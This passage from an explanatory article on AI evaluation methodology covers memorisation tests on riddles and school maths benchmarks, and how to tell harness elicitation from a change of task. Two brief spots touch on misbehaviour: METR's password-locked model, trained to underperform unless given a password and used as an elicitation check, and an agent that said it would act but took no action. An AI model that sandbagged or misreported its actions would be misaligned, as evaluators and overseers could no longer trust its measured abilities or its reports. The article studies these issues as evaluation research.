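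Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the original riddles, by giving them the first 40 per cent of each text and asking for the rest. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, and Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones as Claude did. Memorising a riddle evidently makes a model more likely to get the altered version wrong, but a model can know the original and still notice that the question has changed.

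## New versions of mathematics problems that are harder than the originals

Another way to test whether a model has memorised a mathematics problem is to change the numbers. The correct answer changes, so the evaluator works out a new one, but the difficulty should stay the same, as in a paraphrase test. If the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, a model may do worse simply because it makes more mistakes.

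Much of this work uses GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because they are public, models' training data may include them.

### Templates with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range of values, and sets conditions, for example that the answer must be a whole number. They drew 50 sets of values per template to make 50 new tests of 100 problems each. They also made GSM-NoOp, a version in which each problem contains an extra statement that should not affect the answer.

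They ran 25 models, including these:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on versions of the problems with new names and numbers than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some originals had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

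Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it. Memorisation could explain this, because a renamed problem keeps its old answer and a model that remembers the answer will still be right. But harder arithmetic could explain it equally well, since new names don't make the sums harder. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need new numbers that are as easy to work with as the old ones.

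### Larger numbers and accumulated slips

According to Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, the new numbers were harder to work with. They examined the one template that the Apple researchers printed as an example. The original problem has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The solver finds the number of balls by calculating 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 and then 62 − 48 = 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original problem. It could produce one with 295 toys, including 70 blocks, 45 animals and 60 rings. The method is the same, but the solver must calculate 70 + 45 + 60 = 175 and then 295 − 175 = 120.

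As in the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates add up over several steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will answer a four-step problem correctly 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴). At 97 per cent accuracy per step, that falls to 89 per cent (0.97⁴). The score drops by more than seven points even though the model chooses the right operations every time. With eight steps, the same change in accuracy lowers the score from 92 to 78 per cent.

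Ivanova and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for the toy problem by testing two models on plain additions, using numbers from the template's ranges and from smaller ranges that include the original values. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three operations right was 82.1 per cent with the template's ranges and 86.6 per cent with the smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points in the Apple test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

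This calculation covers a single template, and the critics chose the smaller ranges themselves. It also seems to overestimate how often Phi makes arithmetic errors. Even with the smaller ranges, it implies that these errors alone would make the model fail 13 per cent of the time, but the model failed only 12 per cent of the 100 original problems for any reason.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had to widen the ranges somewhat to get enough valid versions of each problem, but they argue that the numbers remain well within what the models can handle. As evidence, they checked the equations in the answers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions.

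The difference between the two figures is small, but it grows over several steps. For a four-step problem, 0.989⁴ is 95.7 per cent and 0.983⁴ is 93.4 per cent, a loss of 2.3 points. Arithmetic could explain just under a third of the model's published drop of 7.9 points. The rest would need another explanation, such as memorisation, chance or mistakes in setting up the calculation.

The Apple researchers also created versions with one or two extra conditions. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the answer to $24. The hardest also takes 25 per cent off any bill above $10, which brings it to $18. Scores fell steeply on these versions, but because the researchers had made them harder on purpose, the results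 show how well a model handles longer problems and can't show whether it had memorised the short ones.

### How much 100 questions can show

A model that would get 85 per cent of a large pool of similar questions right will usually score between 78 and 92 per cent on a random 100 of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues had 5,000 answers per model for the new versions but only 100 for the originals. Their statistical test treated the score on the originals as exact, which made many of the drops in score look more certain than they were.

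Chance also explains much of the variation between the 50 new tests, which the researchers had found striking. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. For a model that averages 82 per cent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points between the best and worst of 50 such tests.

Ivanova and colleagues redid the comparison with a test that allows for error in both scores. Only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference, and one of those, Llama 3 8B, had improved. When they compared groups of seven models instead of one model at a time, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

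Two of the four significant results probably come from a mistake in the Apple paper's table. The table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new problems, 25.6 per cent, with the same standard deviation, although they had scored 50 and 33 per cent on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the models again. Gemma 7B scored 48.0 per cent on the original problems and 47.7 on the new ones, so its apparent collapse disappeared. Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0 to 47.4 per cent, whereas the Apple paper's table shows a large gain.

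Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a simple problem gets it right every time, so the answer shouldn't be treated like the toss of a weighted coin. A model that solves the original should also solve every version in which only the names differ, and Gemma 2 9B did not. This is a reasonable complaint about the model's consistency, but inconsistency is not evidence of memorisation, and it doesn't make the score on 100 originals any more precise.

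Długosz and colleagues used a more sensitive method, which compares each original problem with its own 50 versions. Eight of the 20 open models they tested showed a significant drop when considered one at a time, but only Phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models.

The other models may also have dropped, even though their results were not significant. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average loss was 5.3 points. The models all answered the same problems, so their results are not independent. We would expect this pattern if the new versions were slightly harder for everyone, although widespread leakage of the originals could also produce it.

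Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the numbers in the new problems tend to be larger. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The eight models then wrote a short Python function for each problem, and the computer did the arithmetic. When Phi-2 did the arithmetic itself, it had scored 60.0 per cent on the originals and 39.7 per cent on the new versions. With Python it scored 63.0 and 66.6 per cent, gains of 3 and 27 points. Phi-2 could evidently work out how to solve most of these problems but often got the arithmetic wrong when the numbers were larger.

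Mirzadeh and colleagues say they want to assess logical reasoning rather than arithmetic. For that purpose, letting the computer do the arithmetic is an accommodation, and the Python version is the better test.

### Whether the extra statement was irrelevant

The drops on GSM-NoOp are much too large to be due to chance, as Ivanova and colleagues agree. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The expected answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

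Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so this looks like a mistake. o1-preview also appears to be mistaken on a problem that asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The model took 10 per cent off today's prices. A third example is less clear. Someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins from this purchase". The answer key gives $60. Both OpenAI models left out the donated items and answered $39. Their reading is defensible because the condition would otherwise serve no purpose.

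*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to measure how much such ambiguity matters. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experiment used new statements that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant, and approved only 117. One rejected statement said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change his points total and make the answer key wrong. One approved statement said that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls.

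With all 945 statements, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. With the 117 approved ones, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) lost between zero and two points, within sampling error. The GPT-4o version dates from 2024, so progress since then can't explain why its drop disappeared, and the wording of the statements must have mattered.

However, the filtering was done by a language model, GPT-5.5. If it tends to be misled by the same statements as other models, it may have removed the ones that best expose the weakness by labelling them ambiguous. Claude Opus also judged the statements, approving about 36 per cent of them compared with GPT-5.5's 12 per cent. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with that selection too, which is somewhat reassuring, but both judges are language models. Giving the problems to people would be a better check. A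 model that acts on a statement nearly everyone ignores has made a mistake, but if many people act on it too, the evaluator should repair or drop the problem.

### New problems matched to the old ones

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Scale AI, the data company where Zhang, Da and colleagues worked, had people write entirely new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples with a certain number of steps and wrote new problems with the same number. One problem asks what price per share Lee must sell at to make $24 on six shares bought for $40 each. The answer is $44.

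The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This removed about a third of the problems, because the key was wrong, the wording was unclear or the second solver was careless. Of the 1,419 that remained, 1,375 passed a further review. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, which had also caused trouble in Apple's templates, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 problems to make the answer sizes match. They called the resulting set of 1,205 problems GSM1k.

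They also compared the difficulty of the two sets directly:

- 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 20 per cent.
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which their developers had trained before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

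None of these checks is conclusive by itself. Fourteen people solving about four problems each are too few to reveal a small difference in difficulty, and their speed isn't quite the same as error rate, which is what matters for a model. The comparison with older models is also weak evidence if, as seems likely, they solved very few problems of either kind. But all three checks support the same conclusion, and Apple's test had no comparable human measure.

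Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Each set has more than 1,200 problems, so for a model scoring near 50 per cent, the sampling error in the difference between the two scores is about four points in either direction. The largest drops are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

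Zhang and colleagues also looked for memorisation more directly, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Harder problems alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so it suggests that some models had memorised part of GSM8K. However, the correlation explains only about a third of the variation between models.

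A model that has memorised some of the answers may still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored about six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but still got more than half of GSM1k right. A model may also have seen GSM8K in training and show no drop, because it could have solved the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues think this is likely for the strongest models. Comparing the two scores therefore shows how much memorisation inflated the GSM8K score, but not whether GSM8K had leaked into the training data.

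### Edits that break the solution method

Matching new problems to old ones can expose memorised answers, but a model may also have memorised a method and apply it where it doesn't work. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) was designed to test for this. It edits the most difficult problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, in two ways. The original solution method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one, even though a hard edit may change only a few words.

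For example, someone can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. The 50 pairs each add up to 101, so the answer is 5,050. Asking for the sum from 1 to 200 would be a simple edit, because pairing still works and gives 20,100. Asking for the sum of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 100 would be a hard edit. The first pair now adds up to 10,001 and the second to 9,805, so multiplying one pair's sum by 50 gives the wrong total.

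If a model does worse after simple edits, and the new numbers are no harder to work with, it may have memorised the original answers. A further drop after hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because the model may have applied the old method without checking that it still applied, or it may not have known the new one. *MATH-Perturb* says that the hard versions require harder problem-solving skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes them as more complex.

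Wrong answers can help separate these possibilities. In the example, a model that carelessly reuses the pairing trick would answer 50 × 10,001 = 500,050, while one that doesn't know how to add squares could give almost any number. An evaluator could count how many of the model's mistakes match the old method's result, and do the same for people who have learned that method.

### Finding the cause of a drop

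| Possible cause of a lower score | Comparison that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Harder arithmetic | The same new problems with a calculator, or new numbers of the same size as the old ones |
| Harder problems in general | People's results on both sets, or those of models trained before the originals came out |
| Sampling error | An interval that counts the error in both scores and groups versions of the same problem |
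| A faulty answer key | Answers from people who solve the new problems without seeing the key |
| Memorised answers | Matched new problems, and whether the models most familiar with the original text drop most |
| A memorised method | Whether the wrong answers are the ones that the old method would give |

Memorisation is the hardest cause to establish, because a drop in scores on new problems is evidence of it only once the first four causes are unlikely. GSM1k controls for all four reasonably well. Apple's templates preserve each problem's structure more strictly, but they don't control the size of the numbers.

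Few results exist for 2026 models. The rerun with Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 suggests that models of early 2026 handle these school problems well when the wording is clear. Długosz and colleagues tested only older open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to the latest models. If a model solves nearly all of the old and new problems, its scores on the two sets can differ only slightly, even if it has memorised the originals.

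Apple's generated problems are public, and Scale AI promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on both sets. An evaluator can still use Apple's templates to generate new problems, but should first change the ranges to include the original values.

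## How to tell elicitation from a change of task

In each of the seven cases, the score changed when someone changed the test conditions. An evaluator first has to write down the claim the new score is meant to support in order to decide what it measures. Six checks then catch most changes of task, although none of them is enough by itself.

### Information that depends on the answer

An aid changes the task if only someone who knew the answer could have supplied it, as when Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function. To prevent this, an evaluator can have the harness written by people who haven't seen the answers, or freeze it before choosing the tasks.

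The choice of material can also give information away. Semgrep and Vidoc Security gave their models a whole file that they knew contained the bug. If each of a kernel's 35,000 files is equally likely to be the faulty one, naming it supplies log₂ 35,000 ≈ 15 bits of information, as much as the answers to 15 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If the system's own ranking would have placed the file somewhere in the first 1,000, naming it supplies at most about 10 bits. This calculation measures how much a hint narrows the search, but not how hard the rest of the task is. AISLE's hint about wraparound pointed to the part of the OpenBSD bug that models found hardest, even though it gave no location.

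An aid can pass this check and still change the task. A terminal contains no answers to OSWorld's tasks, but it lets an agent avoid most of the work of operating a screen.

### Tasks that nobody used to design the aid

A repair to the harness should also help on new tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign, and suggests also testing a version of the agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. When models revised the harness for ARC-AGI-3, about two-thirds of the gain disappeared on other games, which would have counted as a warning sign by this standard.

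The new tasks also have to differ enough from the old ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, on four theory-of-mind benchmarks. The builders could study 195 labelled questions out of about 3,900. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent, so it worked on questions its builder had not seen.

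However, Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to code that replaced unreliable reasoning, separate procedures for each benchmark, and strict control of the answer format. Controlling the format is elicitation, but code that works out what a character believes does the reasoning that the benchmarks are supposed to test. The stories in one benchmark, BigToM, are generated from templates, and the best harnesses reduced it to a set of rules. Testing those harnesses on stories from another source might reveal their reliance on these rules, which more stories from the same templates would not.

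The 91 per cent therefore measures the whole system and is poor evidence of GPT-5.4-mini's own theory of mind. Qian and colleagues also propose using such scores to rate the builder. For that purpose, the harness is the builder's answer to the task, so its contribution belongs in the score.

### What the user or attacker would have

A test meant to predict what people can do with a model should include the aids those people would have. Any OpenAI customer can switch on the memory settings that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A programmer can run a project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests that SWE-bench uses for grading.

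What people know when they prompt a model can change over time. Before anyone had found the FreeBSD bug, no attacker would have known which function to give the model. Once the bug is public, an attacker looking for unpatched computers knows exactly where it is. A prompt that points to the function is then realistic for a test of exploiting known bugs, but still not for a test of discovery.

This check works less well for claims about a skill. Nearly everyone has a calculator, but an examiner who wants to measure mental arithmetic will still forbid calculators. Similarly, almost any user could have a language model write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but that wouldn't test whether the model can work through a long procedure step by step without one.

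### A very weak model, or none

If the score stays high after the evaluator replaces the model with a much weaker one, or with no model at all, most of the score may come from the harness. ARC Prize's program that replays human moves gets a perfect score on the public games without any model. Selecting answers with the answer key can also produce a high score without a capable model. A program that guesses at random on questions with four options is right 25 per cent of the time, but if the evaluator uses the key to keep the best of ten independent guesses at each question, it scores 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent.

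For the theory-of-mind harness, an evaluator could replace GPT-5.4-mini's replies with random ones. Any score above chance would then come from the code.

Empty runs can also expose a faulty grader. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested small models in five harnesses on tasks that required them to produce certain files. In 127 of 357 usable runs, none of the required files existed at the end, but 85 of those 127 runs finished without an error. A grader that treated a normal exit as success would have passed all 85.

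A high score with a weak model may also mean that the task is easy. A low score doesn't rule out that the harness is doing part of the task, because it can do one essential step and leave another to the model. For example, a model that can't recognise a bug will fail even when the harness gives it the function that contains the bug. To detect that kind of help, the evaluator has to run the same model with and without it, as Semgrep did.

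METR suggests a check for the opposite mistake, a harness that elicits too little of a model's ability. The evaluator runs the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which its developers have trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure elicits the model's full ability, the lock should not change the score.

### Control items

A control item resembles a test item but has a different correct answer, so a model that always gives the same answer gets one of them wrong. The repaired FreeBSD function is a good example. An evaluator can combine the results for the two versions by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

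J = (share of faulty items flagged) − (share of sound items flagged).

J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a model that calls everything vulnerable scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0 on average. The six models Fort tested found the bug in every run on the faulty function but also flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs, so J is 100 − 67 = 33 percentage points.

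The formula gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which would be misleading for a scan of an operating system, where sound functions vastly outnumber faulty ones. A low J on controls that closely resemble the original, such as the repaired function, also doesn't predict the false-alarm rate on ordinary code.

Controls can be useful for puzzles too. Apple's impossible river crossings would have been good controls if the grader had accepted "there is no solution" as the correct answer.

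### The answer and difficulty of a rewording

After rewording a question, the evaluator needs a new answer from someone who works only from the new text and hasn't seen the old answer key. This step often reveals flaws. Only 68 of 100 altered medical questions remained after a clinician reviewed them, and Scale AI discarded about a third of its new arithmetic problems after second solvers worked through them.

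The evaluator then has to compare the difficulty of the two versions, preferably by giving each version to a different group of people from the same population. If human accuracy falls from 80 per cent on the original to 75 per cent on the rewording, the evaluator needs about 1,100 independent answers to each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 14 people who compared Scale AI's problems with the originals solved only about four of each kind.

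Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Larger numbers, for example, may add more errors for a small model than for a careful person. Human results are still the best evidence that a rewording is fair when the claim compares models with people. When the claim is that a model has memorised the original, the evaluator also needs a control for whatever is hard for models.

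### Differential boost

Research on school testing offers a statistical way to tell an accommodation from a modification. If an aid only removes an irrelevant obstacle, it should help test-takers who face that obstacle more than those who don't. The difference between the two gains is called the differential boost:

D = (s₁′ − s₁) − (s₂′ − s₂).

Here s₁ is the average score of the group that faces the obstacle, and s₂ is the average score of the other group. A dash marks scores obtained with the aid. A stricter version, called the interaction hypothesis, also requires that the second group gain nothing from the aid.

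To adapt this to models, suppose model A often formats its commands incorrectly and model B rarely does. The table compares an aid that corrects the format with a hint that reveals where the answer is.

| Aid | Model A | Model B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format repair | 40% to 65% | 70% to 73% | 25 − 3 = 22 points |
| Hint about the answer | 40% to 65% | 70% to 92% | 25 − 22 = 3 points |

Model A gains the same amount from both aids, so its scores alone don't distinguish them. The hint also helps Model B, which has no formatting problem.

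The same calculation can compare sets of questions instead of test-takers. When Phi-2 could use a computer for the arithmetic, its score rose by 27 points on mathematics problems rewritten with larger numbers but only 3 points on the originals. The 24-point difference between these gains supports the view that arithmetic was the obstacle on the rewritten problems.

A large boost does not prove that an aid is fair. The evaluator must identify the affected models in advance, for example by counting badly formatted commands in earlier runs. If the evaluator defines them as the models that gained most, D will be positive by construction.

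The result can also depend on the scale. Suppose an aid raises one model's success rate from 10 to 30 per cent and another's from 90 to 97 per cent. In percentage points, the weaker model gains almost three times as much, but the stronger model could gain at most 10 points. In odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the gains are nearly equal, because the aid multiplies the weaker model's odds by 3.9 and the stronger model's by 3.6.

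Weak models may also gain most from an aid that does the task for them. Qian and colleagues found that their harnesses helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash, but those harnesses had taken over much of the reasoning. Conversely, a legitimate repair can produce no differential boost if every test-taker faces the obstacle, as when a harness harms every model by cutting off half the instructions.

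The most serious objection is that an evaluator can't use differential boost to determine whether an obstacle is irrelevant to the skill being tested. Reading a passage aloud in a reading test would probably help pupils with dyslexia more than others, but it still removes the need to read. A terminal might likewise help agents that are bad at clicking the most. Someone must still decide whether the step an aid removes is part of the skill.

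### Scaffolds compared on GAIA

An evaluator can run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks to learn how much of a score comes from the model. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* with five models, three scaffolds and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second has separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third has the model write a complete plan before carrying it out.

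On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in the simple loop and 84 per cent with a planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap is the study's headline result. However, the simple loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with the loop measure the effects of structure and tools together, as Starace acknowledges.

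The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they allow a cleaner comparison. These are their scores on the harder questions:

| Model | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Difference in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.7% | 82.4% | 1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 71.0% | 3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
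| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

With the same tools, the gap for Opus was small enough to be due to chance. Structure still made a large difference for Haiku, and Gemini did better with the scaffold that worked worst for Haiku.

The 28-point gap also depends on how Starace counted crashed runs. A fault involving Anthropic's software interface ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater, and the 28-point figure excludes them. Counting them all as failures cuts the gap to 14 points, while counting them all as successes raises it to 31. The fault arose after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation, which suggests that these runs were long and perhaps harder than average. If so, excluding them exaggerates the gap.

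Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, that held on easier questions but not on harder ones, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Those two scaffolds had identical tools for Haiku but different tools for Sonnet and Opus, so the Sonnet and Opus gaps include the effect of tools. Wang and Huang couldn't settle the question for small models either, because scores near zero or the maximum distorted the trend. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a strong model will do equally well in any reasonable scaffold.

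### Whether a score splits into model and harness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four models with four general-purpose harnesses. They matched the tasks, tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, and ran every task four times. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, two of the models had these average scores:

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
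| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% | −3.9 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% | +32.2 points |

DeepSeek leads in one harness and MiniMax in the other. DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead is small for 45 tasks and may be chance, but the models' gains from changing harness differ by 36 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. This difference, calculated in the same way as differential boost, shows that OpenCode suits MiniMax much better than it suits DeepSeek, but doesn't explain why.

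Zhang and colleagues also record whether each run ends normally and leaves something the grader can assess, regardless of whether the answer is right. This separates some failures of execution from failures to solve the task, but it doesn't measure ability. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several days, the model Kimi K2.7 finished every run properly in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0. In OpenCode it finished 88 per cent of its runs properly and scored 70.4. According to the run records, in some Codex CLI runs the model said it would act and then took no action.

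Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, go further and estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)),

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ the scaffold's and βⱼ the task's difficulty. A model with ability 1 in a scaffold with ability 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of solving a task of difficulty 1. In a scaffold with ability −0.5, its chance is 38 per cent.

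The method can predict results for a new pairing of model and scaffold if each has appeared in other runs. Ge and colleagues measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. For new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, it did so 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task.

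Adding the model's ability to the scaffold's assumes that a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by the same amount. The results for DeepSeek and MiniMax don't fit this assumption, and Starace's statistical test rejected it for the GAIA scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that it may fail as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. Their method predicts missing scores well, but is less reliable for separating the model's contribution to a score from the scaffold's.

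Raising a scaffold's ability by 1 has the same effect in the formula as lowering the difficulty of every task by 1. Even if the formula fitted perfectly, an evaluator would still have to look at what the scaffold does to tell whether it had elicited more from the model or made the tasks easier.

The most direct way to tell elicitation from a change of task is to remove the harness's parts one at a time. Wang and Huang tried this on Mingbird, their own harness, which runs six checks before it accepts a model's claim to have finished. Switching off all six made no clear difference to the average score. With the smallest model, removing one rule against repeating the same action lowered the score by 41 percentage points. So a harness's designers can be wrong about which part of it matters.

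### What existing checklists cover

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist the institute uses in its own work. The checklist's first heading, scientific rigour, covers choosing a suitable baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage and allowing for differences between development and test tasks. The second, internal knowledge sharing, covers reporting results in a consistent format and including techniques that didn't work. The third, elicitation craftsmanship, covers fixing egregious failures, designing prompts and scaffolds, using tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help.

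The rules on leakage and test tasks cover much of the first two checks above. The AI Security Institute also recommends considering how attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, which affects what aids they would have. A complicated system of several agents might be realistic for a well-funded group but not for a beginner.

None of the three headings covers whether an aid has changed the skill being tested. The institute even lists generating several answers and choosing the best as an elicitation technique, without saying who or what does the choosing. This reflects its goal of not underestimating dangerous abilities. An evaluator who follows the checklist should still apply the other checks before claiming that a model has a particular skill.

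The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also doesn't cover scaffold design in depth. It refers readers to METR's protocol and other guidance.

### Rating what a task demands

Evaluators might more easily settle disagreements about which skill a task tests if they rated each version of the task on the same scales. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) provides 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, comprehension, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale has a rubric for rating how much of that ability a question requires.

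The ADeLe Team used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with the abilities they require. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common. The highest overlap was 40 per cent, for the science benchmark SciBench. The team also used the ratings to predict whether 15 language models would succeed on questions from unfamiliar tasks. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 73 to 85 per cent of the time, so the scales capture something about difficulty.

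Comparing a task before and after a change would be a new use for them. Let dₖ(T) be the demand of the original task on ability k, dₖ(T′) the demand of the changed version, and C the set of abilities that the test is meant to measure. The change would count as an accommodation if

dₖ(T′) = dₖ(T) for every ability k in C.

Demands outside C could fall without changing the construct. For example, if an evaluator gives the model the faulty function, the demand on knowledge of memory errors probably stays the same, but the demand on attention falls. So does the rating for volume, which represents how long the task would take a person. This is a change of task if the claim is about discovering bugs, because attention to a large body of code then belongs in C, but it need not be if the claim is about recognising memory errors.

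The raters should not know which version is the original or which result the evaluator hopes for. They would also need a full description of the harness, because they can't tell from the wording of an ARC-AGI-3 or OSWorld task what the agent can remember or whether it may use a terminal. The ADeLe Team says the first version of its scales dates from March 2025, before much more capable models and agents appeared, and calls for newer versions. The levels may also be too coarse to capture small changes. Switching from two-digit to three-digit addition might not change any rating, even if it lowers a small model's score by several points.

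Ratings can't settle every dispute, because someone still has to choose C, but they would make that choice visible. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, for example, both sides might agree that the Standard harness requires more note-keeping and disagree only about whether note-keeping belongs in C.

### The seven cases against the checks

In the table, a dash means that the check doesn't apply.

| Case | Depends on the answer? | Helps on unseen tasks? | Would the user have it? | Works with a weak model or none? | Control items | Answer and difficulty checked? | Result |
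|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty function handed over | Yes | Only if someone locates each bug | Only for known locations | Very small models succeed | Many false alarms | – | Change of task for claims about discovery |
| Memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 | No | Yes | Yes | No known test | None known | – | Disputed: does note-keeping belong to the skill? |
| Terminal in OSWorld | No | Yes | Depends on the software | No known test | None known | – | Disputed: office work or use of a screen? |
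| Program for the Tower of Hanoi | No | Where a short program exists | Yes | A textbook program is enough | Scattered disks, not tried | – | Disputed: planning or execution? |
| Best attempt chosen with the answer key | Yes | Only with a key for each task | Only if they can recognise success | Yes, even with random guesses | None known | – | Change of task for claims about single attempts |
| Reworded questions | – | – | – | – | Puzzles in a new setting | People solved the riddles, but not both medical versions | Disputed for the medical questions |
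| New mathematics problems | – | – | – | – | Same problems with Python | People compared Scale AI's problems, but not Apple's | Disputed for Apple's templates |

The first and fifth cases are the easiest to classify, because both depend on knowing the answer. The memory settings, the terminal and the program contain no answers, so those disputes are about which steps belong to the skill. More runs of the same test won't resolve them. For the last two cases, having people answer both versions of the questions might settle much of the disagreement.

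### What to report

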